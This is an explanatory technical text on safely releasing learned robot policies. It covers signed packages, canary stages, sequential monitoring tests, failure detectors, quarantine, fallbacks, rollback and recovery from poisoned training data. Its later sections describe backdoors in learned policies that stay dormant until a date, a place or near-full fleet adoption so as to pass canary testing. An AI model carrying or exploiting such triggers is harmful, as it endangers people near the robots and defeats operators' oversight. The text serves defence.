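The weights alone are not enough, because other files also affect what a policy does. A robot usually multiplies the network's outputs by scaling constants to turn them into joint movements. If someone doubled those constants, the arm would move twice as far while the hash of the weights stayed the same. The signed description should therefore cover the whole package:

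| Signed entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hashes and sizes of the weights, scaling constants, text and image processing files, and program code | The robot can reject an altered or incomplete package |
| Release counter | The robot can reject an older version |
| Compatible processors, arms, grippers and camera mountings | The robot can refuse a policy made for a different body |
| Hash of the training record | Staff can trace the recordings, base model and code behind this version |
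| Hash of the test report, which itself contains the package's hashes | Staff can confirm that this exact package passed |

The training record can be a list of 32-byte hashes, one for each recording. For the 9,834 recordings from the 96-robot run, the list would take up about 315 kilobytes, compared with about 15.5 terabytes for the recordings themselves. The robot needs only the hash of the list. If staff later find a poisoned recording, they can search the lists to see which policy versions were trained on it. The hash shows that nobody has changed the list since the signing, but it doesn't prove that the list was accurate, because an intruder in the training system could have used other data and filed a false list.

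The link to the test report fails if engineers change the weights after testing. They often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, so that it fits on the robot's processor. The compressed file has a different hash and the model may behave differently, so the final tests have to use the file that the robots will run.

Uptane also allows a manufacturer to require signatures from several roles on the same file. A robot operator could give one key to the training team and another to the testing team, and configure every robot to require both signatures. An intruder or hurried engineer with only one key could not then release an untested policy.

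Adapters, small sets of added weights like those that sites in DECENT-VLA could train, need more care than complete models. The robot's policy depends on both the adapter and its base model, so two genuine files can still produce a bad policy together. Three base versions and ten adapters make 30 possible pairs, and the operator may have tested only a few. An adapter's signed description should therefore include the hash of its base model, and the robot should load only pairs that the operator has approved.

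Uptane permits partial updates, which save bandwidth by sending only the differences between two versions. The robot should check the difference file first, then rebuild the complete weights and compare their hash with the signed one before loading them. If the update adds numbers to the old weights, different processors may round the results differently, which would change the hash. A file that records the exact changed bytes avoids this.

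Frequent retraining is hard to combine with offline signing. Wang and colleagues' trainer sent out a new version every 50 training steps, too often for a person to sign each one with an offline key. An operator could let an automated key sign these versions for a few supervised test robots, and require people to sign with offline keys before any version goes to the rest of the fleet. Where the policy runs in a data centre, as in the 96-robot system, the servers must run the checks before they load the weights. The robots then need a separate way to verify that their movement commands come from those servers.

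### What a signature cannot prove

A signature proves who approved an update, not that the policy is safe. Waymo's school-bus software, Jeep's update and CrowdStrike's rule file all came from their real makers, so they would have passed even a perfect signature check.

The Uptane standard explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package or break-ins at the systems that build the software. For these it suggests adding tools such as in-toto, which has each stage of production sign a record of what it received and what it produced. These records can expose a policy that skipped its tests or changed between two stages. But if the policy learned a backdoor from poisoned recordings, every stage may have worked as intended, and all the signatures will be valid.

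## Releasing the update in stages

A policy can carry valid signatures, pass every test and still fail in ordinary work. A careful operator therefore installs each new policy on a few robots first, called a canary group, and gives it to the rest of the fleet only if those robots do no worse than robots on the old version.

### From the first robots to the whole fleet

*Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a fleet of vial-handling robots that is about to get a new policy for opening caps. The operator first chooses the canary group and sets the gates, such as a limit on how often a cap slips. It should write these down before the release, because people who are keen to ship can explain away almost any result once they have seen it. It then installs the policy on the canary group and waits until the group has operated under it for a planned number of robot-days, miles or attempts, which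 is called its exposure.

Meanwhile, other robots do the same kind of work with the old version. The operator compares the two groups over the same days, since a comparison with last month would also pick up any change in the weather or the workload. If the new version passes every gate, a larger group gets it and the process repeats. If caps slip more often, the operator stops the rollout and gives the affected robots no more work. If the result is unclear, the operator extends the stage.

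*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix randomly assigns a small share of users to the new version of its app and another share to a copy of the previous one. A robot operator could do the same, reinstalling the old policy on the comparison robots so that both groups restart. If only the robots receiving the new policy restart, and restarting clears a memory problem, the new policy may look better than it is for a few days.

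Car makers also send updates to small groups first, according to Motor1's *Automakers Are Quietly Halting Weekly OTA Updates*. They are moving towards fewer, larger updates, according to both that article and Kalmowitz's *Automakers Are Changing How They Roll Out Over-The-Air Updates* (2026). This leaves more time to test each update, but engineers have more changes to search through when one causes a regression.

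Robot companies have published less about staged releases. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes how Agility Robotics, whose humanoids work in warehouses and factories, delivers software, models and calibrations over the air. The slides prioritize quick repair over preventing failures, and give no canary sizes or gates. Quick repair is a good priority when a failure stalls a robot, but it comes too late if the failure injures someone.

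Small operators run a similar trial. In a forum thread by hadiaali, *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, one engineer recommends starting a robot on new firmware while keeping the old version as the default. Staff make the new version the default only after it passes their checks, so a robot that crashes before then restarts on the old one. Another contributor blames mixed-version fleets for most of the unexplained faults that wake engineers at night. A canary stage deliberately creates a mixed fleet, so every log entry needs to record which version the robot was running.

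There is little evidence that canary stages work for learned policies. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that most of the research on them concerns ordinary software, and calls the usual choices of how long to watch and when to roll back "operational folklore". In *ICAN-Deploy*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) built a release process for robots that ends in a canary stage, and ran it 100 times on a simulated arm. They tested whether the robot's certified identity stayed the same during an update, not whether the canary stage caught bad policies. Their method keeps that identity constant by leaving version numbers out of it. The robot therefore doesn't have to be recertified for each trial, but the certificate provides no evidence about how the new version behaves.

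### Choosing the canary group

The group should cover every difference between robots that might affect the policy. *Physical AI* warns that a better fleet average can hide a regression on one gripper revision. *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International* describes a similar pattern in driver-assistance software, in which a change gives correct results but takes more computing time, so cars with one configuration start to run hot. Their software then drops out or restarts at times that look random across the fleet.

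A group of robots drawn at random can miss rare types. If 100 robots in a fleet of 5,000 have an older gripper, a random group of 50 has about a 36% chance of including none of them. It is better to sort the fleet by hardware, type of site and climate, then draw at random within each category. Rare types also need more than their proportional share. For the older gripper, that share is one robot, which would provide only seven robot-days of operation in a week, whereas 20 would provide 140.

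Some conditions are seasonal, so a canary stage needs time as well as variety to cover them. A stage run in July would show little about how an update handles snow, and it would have been a poor test of Waymo's school-bus software because few school buses run then.

Volunteers can find obvious faults, as Tesla's early-access drivers did within a day, but their results are a poor guide to how an update will perform on everyone else's machines. People who sign up for early releases are likely to be more attentive than average, and may take over before a mistake becomes a crash. Sites that volunteer may have newer robots, better networks or more staff. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would therefore mix the effect of the new version with the effects of these differences. An operator that needs consent can avoid this by asking for volunteers and then randomly assigning half of them to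 the old version.

Staff should also check that the expected number of robots are reporting, because a surprisingly small group usually means that something in the experiment has gone wrong. Lindon and Malek (2020) describe a test for this in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*. If the new version crashes a robot so badly that it can't send data, a count of reported errors will miss the worst failures. The operator should therefore compare all the robots assigned to each version, including any that stopped reporting or failed to install the update.

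Versions are also harder to compare when robots work side by side. If a canary robot stops in an aisle, robots on the old version wait behind it and their results get worse too, so the two versions look more alike than they are. An operator can avoid this by updating whole sites at a time, but each group then needs several sites, because results may differ more between two warehouses than between two versions of a policy.

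### How much exposure a stage needs

Suppose a new fault causes one serious event per $m$ robot-days on average. The chance of seeing at least one event in $E$ robot-days is

$$P = 1 - e^{-E/m}.$$

Suppose an update to a fleet of 5,000 robots has a fault that causes one serious event per 2,000 robot-days. A canary group of 50 robots accumulates 350 robot-days in a week, which gives a 16% chance that the fault will show up. If the operator sees nothing and updates everyone, the fleet will average 2.5 serious events a day. A group of 500 robots accumulates 3,500 robot-days in a week, which raises the chance to 83%. For a 95% chance, the stage needs about 6,000 robot-days, which would take 500 robots 12 days or 50 robots four months.

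| Stage | Robot-days | Chance of seeing a fault that strikes once per 20 robot-days | Once per 2,000 | Once per 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 robots, 1 day | 50 | 92% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 robots, 1 week | 350 | Over 99.9% | 16% | 2% |
| 500 robots, 1 week | 3,500 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 16% |
| 500 robots, 12 days | 6,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 5,000 robots, 1 week | 35,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 83% |

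Operators should size each stage by exposure rather than by a customary percentage. One per cent of a fleet of 5,000 is 50 robots, which is too few to find the fault in a week. One per cent of a fleet of 500,000 is 5,000 robots, which would probably have 17 or 18 serious events in that week, far more than needed to detect the problem. It makes sense to start with a small, short stage that catches the common faults, then expand to one large enough to find the rarest fault the operator is unwilling to release.

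In practice the odds of catching a faulty version are worse, because the old version has serious events too. Suppose it has one per 10,000 robot-days. Even if the new version is just as good, 500 robots have a 30% chance of at least one event in a week, so a gate that stops the release after a single event would block many good versions. Requiring two events reduces the chance of blocking a good version to 5%, but it also reduces the chance of stopping the faulty version in that week from 83% to 62%.

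A small fleet may be unable to find such a fault this way. All 96 robots in the phone-packaging study would need about two months to accumulate 6,000 robot-days. A fleet that retrains constantly also has to freeze one version for the whole stage, because robot-days on one version are only indirect evidence about the next.

Robot-days are a poor measure if the robots rarely meet the situation that matters. A gate for the vial policy could require both a number of days and 3,000 opened caps, with a minimum for each type of cap. The bounds for clean trials in the section on testing also apply to these counts.

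### Signals for the gates

Crashes and injuries matter most, but they are usually too rare to show quickly whether an update should move to the next stage. Human takeovers and near misses happen more often. If the old version needs a takeover every ten robot-days, 500 robots should have about 350 in a week. A 20% rise would add 70, which is nearly four standard deviations if the takeovers are independent. The operator still has to check from past records that takeovers rise when serious events do, since a more hesitant policy can need more takeovers and still be safer.

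Staff who know that a robot has a new policy may take over sooner than usual, which raises the takeover count and makes the policy look worse. Hiding the version from them helps, provided someone else knows it and can intervene. Takeovers can also hide a policy's failures if the gate uses only the success rate. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Sirius-Fleet, a system that requests human help when it predicts trouble. In the third round on real robots, the policy succeeded in 96.3% of attempts with human help and 71.5% without it.

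Recording near misses requires a sensor that does not depend on the policy. If a new version stops recognising people in dark clothing, it will not record its near misses with them. A separate laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle would still record these events.

An update can also make long delays more common without changing the average response time. For a robot arm, an occasional half-second pause could be worse than a slightly slower response every time. Lindon and colleagues, whose example is the delay before a video starts, compare the whole distribution of delays for this reason. With a single check at 95% confidence, their formulas require about 14,000 measurements from each group to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points anywhere in the distribution. A fleet can collect response times quickly enough for this, but crashes are too rare.

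### Software that detects failures as they happen

Runtime failure detectors can flag problems when nobody is watching the robots. Sirius-Fleet, an early example for fleets, predicts what a robot's cameras will see next. One part then checks for signs of failures that people have corrected before, and another checks for unfamiliar situations. Over three rounds of human corrections and retraining, the policy's success rate without human help rose from 25% to 71.5% on real robots.

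Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a detector called FLOAT, which compares the policy's internal signals during an attempt with those from human demonstrations. If the attempt stays too far from every demonstration, FLOAT calls a person. Its accuracy, the mean of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it leaves alone, averaged nearly 95% over four real tasks. It caught 97.8% of failures and left 91.3% of successes alone when the robot poured marbles into a bowl, but only 78.0% and 82.5% when the robot hung a mug on a holder. FLOAT also raised a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug, and responded late to a subtle failure.

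These rates are good enough for calling for help, but they make alarm counts a weak basis for deciding whether to release an update to more robots. Suppose a robot hangs 1,000 mugs and fails 50 times. At the measured rates, FLOAT would raise about 39 true alarms and 167 false ones. If a new policy failed 80 times instead, failures would be 60% higher, but total alarms would rise only about 9%, from about 206 to 224.

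The detector may also change with the policy. FLOAT relies on the policy's internal signals, and Yu and colleagues set its threshold again at every stage, using 30 attempts. Sirius-Fleet relaxes its threshold for unfamiliar situations as people intervene less often. Both choices reduce unnecessary calls for help, but fewer alarms under a new version then don't necessarily mean that it fails less. An operator can correct for this by having people review a random sample of attempts from each version, including those without an alarm.

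Newer detectors need less computing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents one that needs no recordings of failures and adds little delay, though it also uses the policy's internal signals. *RAFAIL* (2026) presents one that needs no access to those signals and instead tracks the relationships between objects that matter for the task. A detector that works without the policy's internal signals may suit gates better, because the operator can apply it to both versions with the same settings.

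### Watching the results continuously

Netflix's developers kept repeating tests designed to be run once, which raises the false-alarm rate, so the company adopted sequential tests. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) had already presented such tests for online experiments, where people watch the results as they arrive.

The sequential test that Snyder and colleagues designed for robot policies takes results in pairs. That suits a laboratory, but a working fleet produces events at irregular times, and its two groups often differ in size. The method of Lindon and Malek handles both problems by using only the group that each event came from. Suppose a share $\theta$ of the robots has the new version. If that version is no different, each takeover has a probability $\theta$ of coming from the canary group, on a quiet Sunday as much as on a busy Monday. After $n$ takeovers, $s$ of them in the canary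 group, the simplest form of their evidence score is

$$O = \frac{s!\,(n-s)!}{(n+1)!}\cdot\frac{1}{\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}}.$$

The operator can update the score after every takeover and stop when it reaches 20, the same 5% false-alarm limit as in N-SCORE.

With 500 of 5,000 robots on the new version, $\theta$ is 0.1, so about two of the first 20 takeovers should come from the canary group. Six would give a score of only 5.4, but seven would give 24 and stop the release. At one takeover per ten robot-days, the fleet has 500 a day, so the first 20 would take about an hour. But seven in 20 corresponds to a nearly fivefold rise in the takeover rate. A 50% rise would typically take around 700 takeovers, or a day and a half, to detect. Two serious events in the canary group before any elsewhere give a score of 33, which is enough to stop the release.

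Netflix's results show how fast detection can be when events are plentiful. Lindon and colleagues took about 65 seconds to detect slower video starts and 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. Their earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and Malek report that a bug affecting about 60% of devices was detected in less than a second. These are individual successes, so they don't show how many regressions went undetected.

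An operator can speed up the comparison further by adjusting for differences between robots that existed before the update, such as how often each one needed help. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) found that this kind of adjustment shortened canary tests of a streaming app.

A test designed for continuous monitoring can miss more real effects than a conventional test when the operator checks the results only a few times. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a conventional test with five planned checks detected a real effect 87% of the time, and a continuously valid test detected it 69% of the time. With a check after every pair of patients, the conventional test detected it 10% of the time and the continuously valid test 75%. A robot operator could use continuous tests to stop a harmful release, and a few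 planned checks to decide whether to expand a promising one.

The guarantees also depend on assumptions that real data may violate. If one blocked aisle causes ten takeovers, a test that treats them as independent will exaggerate the evidence. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied one kind of sequential detector to real forecasting data, and the detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends first counting alarms on clean data, which an operator can do by running the whole procedure with the old version in both groups. If the alarm still goes off, the operator has to fix the test before relying on it.

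### Urgent security fixes

Caution is harder to justify when the update closes a security hole. Aldea (2026), in *The reasons why you should never ignore your car's software updates*, warns that putting off updates can leave a car less secure and less safe. But Mihalascu, in *Yes, Your Car Needs Software Updates. Even After You Buy It*, points out that a car software update, unlike a phone update, can affect safety-critical systems.

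A rough calculation can help operators decide how long a canary stage should last. Suppose 1% of security fixes have a fault that would disable the fleet and that a canary stage would catch, and attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of disabling the robots that lack the fix. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a canary stage justifies up to ten days of delay (1% divided by 0.1% per day). If someone publishes working attack code and the daily chance rises to 5%, the limit falls to about five hours. Operators rarely know these probabilities well, but the calculation shows why they shouldn't use the same waiting period for every update.

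Even a few hours is plenty of time to find an update that, like CrowdStrike's, stops machines from starting. Subtler faults are likely to be missed. In five hours, 500 robots accumulate about 104 robot-days, which gives only a 5% chance of seeing the serious fault in the earlier example.

Operators can also rush out a fix more safely if they release it separately from any new policy, because there is less to test and the robots' learned behaviour stays the same. The move towards fewer, larger updates makes this harder unless car makers keep a separate route for urgent fixes. Temporary protection can also allow time for a canary stage. For example, Unitree owners could turn off Bluetooth while waiting for new firmware. Operators should keep the later stages short, because an attacker who obtains the fix from one canary robot can compare it with the old software and find the vulnerability.

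### Faults and attacks that wait

A canary stage can reveal only what happens during it. Some ordinary faults take longer to appear, such as a bug that fills a robot's memory over six weeks. An attacker can also delay the harm deliberately. A backdoor that activates on 1 March will pass any stage that ends in February, and one that activates at a particular customer's loading dock will pass unless the canary group works there. Malicious code could also check how many robots have the new version and wait until nearly all of them do.

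The operator can make such triggers harder to use by limiting the information that reaches the policy. A policy that packs boxes needs camera images and instructions, but it seldom needs the date, the robot's location or serial number, or the size of the fleet. Removing those inputs would block the simplest triggers, though a camera can still pick up a wall calendar or a company's logo. Staff can also set the clocks forward on isolated test robots, but this reveals a date trigger only if they test the right date.

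Operators can also keep some robots on the old policy after the main rollout, while still giving them security fixes. In a fleet of 5,000, they could leave 250 robots across different sites on the old policy and still compare the two policies after the canary stage ends. If a backdoor made the new policy fail everywhere on 1 March, those 250 robots would probably still be working, unless the old policy had the same backdoor.

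## Stopping, isolating and repairing after a bad release

Some bad versions will pass every gate. To limit the damage when one does, staff should first halt distribution, freeze shared learning, quarantine suspect robots and contributors, and move the other robots to a safe fallback. These steps can begin within minutes because they don't require a diagnosis. Staff then return the fleet to a working version, find the cause, repair the policy and readmit the quarantined robots, which can take weeks.

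### Halting distribution and learning

To halt distribution, the server stops offering the new version, and robots that have downloaded it cancel the installation. An automatic rule can do this faster than a person. In an example from arc42, which publishes templates for describing software, the system pauses the rollout within ten minutes and alerts staff within five if more than 0.5% of updated devices have a critical fault within any 30 minutes.

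That rule would have stopped a file like CrowdStrike's almost at once. But in a fleet of 3,067 cars it triggers only after 16 critical faults in half an hour, and Waymo's school-bus fault led to 12 known citations in eight weeks. The person on duty therefore also needs the authority to halt a release after one serious report, since a mistaken halt only delays a good version.

Learning has to stop too, or the fleet will train on what the bad policy does. In the 96-robot study, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots can run different policy versions at once, and the shared store keeps only a rolling window of successful recordings. The fleet made about 1,400 attempts an hour, so successes under a bad policy would push older, sound recordings out of the store. The operator should copy the store, stop training, and keep new recordings separately as evidence. A federated server should likewise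 stop combining model changes but keep the ones it has.

### Quarantine and the arithmetic of infection

Robots that received a faulty policy from the central server cannot pass it on, so they need a fallback but don't need to be isolated from one another. Quarantine is for robots that can harm the rest of the fleet, either by infecting nearby machines, as the Unitree flaws allowed, or by sending bad data to the trainer. The server can quarantine a robot that sends bad data by rejecting anything signed with that robot's key.

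The basic epidemic model shows how strict a quarantine has to be. Let $i$ be the share of robots that are infected and $s$ the share that are still vulnerable. Each infected robot has $\beta$ contacts per hour that would infect a vulnerable robot, and it stays infectious for $D$ hours on average. Then

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \frac{i}{D}.$$

The infection grows only while $\beta D s$ is greater than 1. The product $\beta D$, usually written $R_0$, is the number of robots that one infected robot infects when all the others are vulnerable.

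Suppose $R_0$ is 3. One infected robot leads to 3 more, then 9, 27 and 81, for a total of 121 after four rounds. The model predicts that about 94% of a large fleet will eventually be infected if nobody intervenes. The spread stops if the operator cuts either contacts or infectious time by more than two thirds, or makes more than two thirds of the robots immune, for example with a patch.

The effects of partial measures multiply. Suppose each infected robot would otherwise infect three others. If the operator halves contacts and patches 40% of the robots, that number falls to $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ on average. This is just below the threshold of 1, and each robot infected at the start would still lead to about ten infections in total, counting itself. At 0.5 the total would be two, so it is worth aiming well below the threshold.

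In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied how fast and how widely a quarantine must act. They simulated two defences against Code-Red, a self-spreading program that had infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. The first blocked all messages from computers known to be infected. The second blocked any message that matched the program's content, whoever sent it.

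To keep infections below 1% after 24 hours, the defence that blocked infected computers had to react within 20 minutes, and the content filter within two hours. Each infected computer tried ten random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, so it took about 20 minutes to find one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. Blocking it sooner kept the spread below the epidemic threshold, with each infected computer infecting fewer than one other on average. The content filter had more time because a single detection protected every computer.

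If a program spread ten times faster, the first defence had to react within 3 minutes, and the second within 18, to hold infections even to 10%. All these figures are for a defence in which every computer takes part. Code-Red still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable computers when 75% of networks had content filters at their edge. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers. But filters at even the 100 largest providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, could not keep the faster program below 18%, however quickly they reacted.

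Near-complete coverage is more realistic in a robot fleet than on the internet, because Bluetooth reaches only nearby machines and one operator may control every robot's network settings. But a truck that moves robots between warehouses can act as an unblocked path, so transfers should stop as well. Chance also affects the outcome more in a small fleet. Even with 360,000 computers, the simulated infection had reached 55% on average after four hours, but at least 80% in the worst 5% of runs.

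Recovery may be slower for robots. One of the researchers who found the Unitree flaws warned that an infected robot can reject new firmware, and a technician may need days to reach it. The operator then has to rely on cutting off its contact with other machines. Because robots move, staff should bring the robot to a safe state before disconnecting it, or keep a separate channel that can only stop it. They should copy its memory and logs before wiping anything, since these may be the only evidence of how the intruder got in.

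### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping a whole fleet can do a lot of harm, even if it is the obvious response when every robot might be affected. This happened with two robotaxi fleets, although there is no evidence that a bad update caused either stoppage.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

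Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout caused a spike in requests that created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

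A fallback that relies on people can fail for the whole fleet at once. If 1,500 cars each asked for help every ten minutes, assistants would receive 150 requests a minute. At 30 seconds per answer, that would keep 75 assistants fully occupied. With 40 on duty, the queue would grow by 70 requests every minute. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has relative to the size of its fleet.

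The second stoppage happened on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, where Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 cars. At least 100 of them stopped in the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic, and some reportedly stayed inside for nearly two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions, and the police reported no injuries.

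凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a safety routine that stops a car where it is. That would explain why so many stopped together, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published a cause by early September.

After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could also cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A whole fleet might stop when streets are blocked and ambulances are most needed.

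### Choosing a fallback

A robot that can no longer trust its policy can stop in place, go to a safe spot, or keep working within tighter limits.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Working brakes or locked joints | An arm fixed to a bench; any robot about to hit someone | Blocks roads and exits; a humanoid may fall over |
| Reach a safe spot | Sound steering and obstacle detection, enough charge, free space | Cars, delivery robots, warehouse carriers | The faulty policy may be what has to find the spot |
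| Keep working within limits | Knowledge of which situations are unsafe | Faults confined to one task, place or kind of weather | Staff may draw the limits too narrowly |

Stopping in place is the simplest fallback to build and test, so it makes a good last resort, but it is a poor first choice for a car on an elevated road. Moving to the side is better, but a policy that has become worse at recognising obstacles shouldn't steer the car there. The fallback should be a separate, simpler program, preferably with its own distance sensor. The operator should not update it in the same release as the policy, because one bad release could then disable both.

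If a fleet's policy runs on central servers, every robot needs its own software to lower the load and hold still when the connection fails. In the 96-robot system, each reply from the data centre covers about one second of movement, so a robot that loses its connection has almost nothing left to carry out.

Safe spots can also run out. If a depot can take in 60 cars an hour, 1,500 cars need 25 hours, so most of them must find somewhere else to wait and have enough power to do so. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026.

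Tighter operating limits keep most of the service running. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, months after the company had installed software to prevent this. California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The cars kept working on city streets. Such limits work when staff know where the fault appears. If they suspect a backdoor with an unknown trigger, they cannot tell what to restrict, so taking the policy out of service is safer.

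Anyone who can order the whole fleet to stop can also do so as an attack. An operator could let one employee stop a single site but require two signatures to stop every site. The robots could stagger their stops so that they don't all halt in the same aisle. The operator should also rehearse the fallback on a few robots at a time, because an untested fallback may fail just as the policy did.

### Going back to an earlier version

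Rollback is quickest when each robot keeps two bootable copies of its software. The robot runs from the first copy while the updater writes the new version over the second. The updater then checks the signature, marks the second copy for a trial and restarts the robot. If the new version starts properly and passes a few health checks, the robot marks it as good. If the new version crashes several times or never reports that it is healthy, a small start-up program switches the robot back to the first copy without needing the network.

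arc42's example targets are for this automatic return to take at most two minutes and to work in at least 99.9% of failed updates. The example specifies tests on at least 500 devices, which is too few to confirm the 99.9% figure. Even if all 500 recover, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, six times what the target allows. Confirming the target would take about 3,000 tests with no failures. Another target is to resolve 99.5% of update problems without a visit, which would still leave 25 robots to visit if a release broke all 5,000 in a fleet.

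Keeping two copies on the robot protects against a version that cannot start, but it is not enough to protect against one that starts normally, passes every health check and then drives past school buses. The robot also has to keep any file that could stop it from starting, such as a rule file or a calibration, inside each copy, because one bad file in a shared folder would disable both. If staff discover a fault only after the next update, that update may have overwritten the last good version, so a third copy on the operator's servers is worth keeping.

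Several other things can prevent a rollback from working.

**Offline robots.** A robot in a cupboard or on a lorry keeps the bad version and may start work with it weeks later. arc42 sets a target of reaching 99% of active devices within 48 hours, but counts only devices that connected during that time. If 3% of a 5,000-robot fleet is offline, the operator could meet the target without reaching any of those 150 robots. The operator can require a robot that has been offline for more than a day to check for a recall before it moves. The robot then needs a safe way to wait if the network is down.

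A new version may convert the robot's maps or calibration into a format that the old version cannot read. Developers can avoid this by splitting the change across two releases. The first reads both formats but still writes the old one. Developers ship the second, which writes the new format, only after the first has proved reliable. Staff can then go back one release at any point without losing data.

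**Replay protection.** The release counters that stop an attacker from installing an old version also stop the operator from doing so. The operator can package the old policy as a new release instead of lowering the counter. If version 8 is bad, the operator signs the weights from version 7 again and releases them as version 9. An attacker cannot do this without the keys. To do it quickly in an emergency, the operator must be able to reach the holders of the offline keys at night. Operators could also have each robot raise its stored counter only after a version has passed its trial, so that the robot can still return automatically to the first copy.

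**Known security holes.** The earlier version may contain a security flaw that the bad release fixed. If the policy is packaged separately from the rest of the software, staff can restore the old policy and keep the security fix. If they are packaged together, the operator has to either build a new package that combines the old policy with the fix, and test it at least briefly, or isolate the robots while they run the vulnerable version.

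Before a rollback, each robot should safely finish or abandon its task, because replacing a policy while an arm holds a glass vial, for example, could cause the accident that staff are trying to prevent. Staff should then restore the old version on a few robots before the rest, even if only for a few minutes, because the robots' surroundings and other software may have changed since it last ran.

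### Finding the cause

Staff can find the release that introduced a fault by testing the version halfway between the last known good one and the first known bad one, then repeating this on the half that contains the change. Among 1,000 versions, this takes ten tests. If each test needs 120 attempts of four minutes, split between two robots, the search takes about 40 hours. It works only if the tests reveal the fault and the fault remains in later versions. A version with a middling success rate may need more attempts to classify as good or bad.

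The same halving can find a bad contributor. If there is one among 96 robots, staff could retrain without half of the remaining suspects each time and find it in seven rounds. Retraining a large policy seven times is expensive, so it makes sense to first check the history of each recording and which robots shared a driver, a technician or a site. Staff also need a way to provoke the bad behaviour. If a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the logs and recordings from the incident may be the only clue.

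### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

Restoring the old policy stops the harm but discards everything useful the fleet has learned since. To recover it, the operator has to remove the influence of the bad contributions.

The most dependable method is to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from before the first bad contribution and train again without the bad data. Suppose the bad robot joined in round 600 of 1,000, and staff noticed the fault in round 950. The checkpoint must come from round 600 or earlier, so the fleet needs at least 400 rounds of training to reach round 1,000. A checkpoint from round 949 would preserve most of the damage.

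Retraining on pooled recordings takes computing time but no new robot work, if the operator still has the recordings. A rolling store like the one in the 96-robot study may have deleted some of them, and keeping everything that fleet records would take about 15.5 terabytes per working day. In federated learning, every site has to train again and resend its changes. At 0.24 gigabytes a round, 400 rounds come to 96 gigabytes of uploads per site, and some sites may have left or deleted their data.

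A poisoned policy also produces recordings that the fleet later learns from. Suppose one robot's uploads teach the fleet to move its arms through an unsafe space on the way to a box. Other robots then do the same, complete the task and upload recordings that staff mark as successes. Removing only the first robot's uploads would leave the behaviour in hundreds of other recordings. Staff should therefore also set aside, or review again, whatever the fleet recorded while running an affected version. To find everything affected, they need to know which policy version produced each recording, as well as which robot.

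### Reconstructing a policy from stored updates

FedRecover, which Cao, Jia and colleagues published in 2023, saves the sites most of the work of retraining. The server stores the shared model and every site's model change in each round. Once staff have identified the bad contributors, the server replays the training without them.

It cannot simply add up the stored honest changes, because each site computed its change from a model that already contained the attack. FedRecover corrects for this with

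$$\hat{g}_{i,t} = g_{i,t} + H_{i,t}\,(\hat{w}_t - w_t).$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is the change that site $i$ sent in round $t$, $w_t$ is the original model and $\hat{w}_t$ the recovered one. $H_{i,t}$ describes how the site's change varies with the model's weights. It is too large to compute for a real network, so the server approximates it from earlier rounds.

In a model with a single weight, suppose a site's data fit best when the weight is 10, and in each round the site sends an update that would move the weight a tenth of the way there. When the poisoned model's weight was 5, the site sent 0.5. In the replay the weight is 3 and $H$ is −0.1, so the server estimates the update as $0.5 + (-0.1)(3-5) = 0.7$, which is exactly what the site would have sent. Real networks are less regular, so the estimates have small errors that build up over the rounds.

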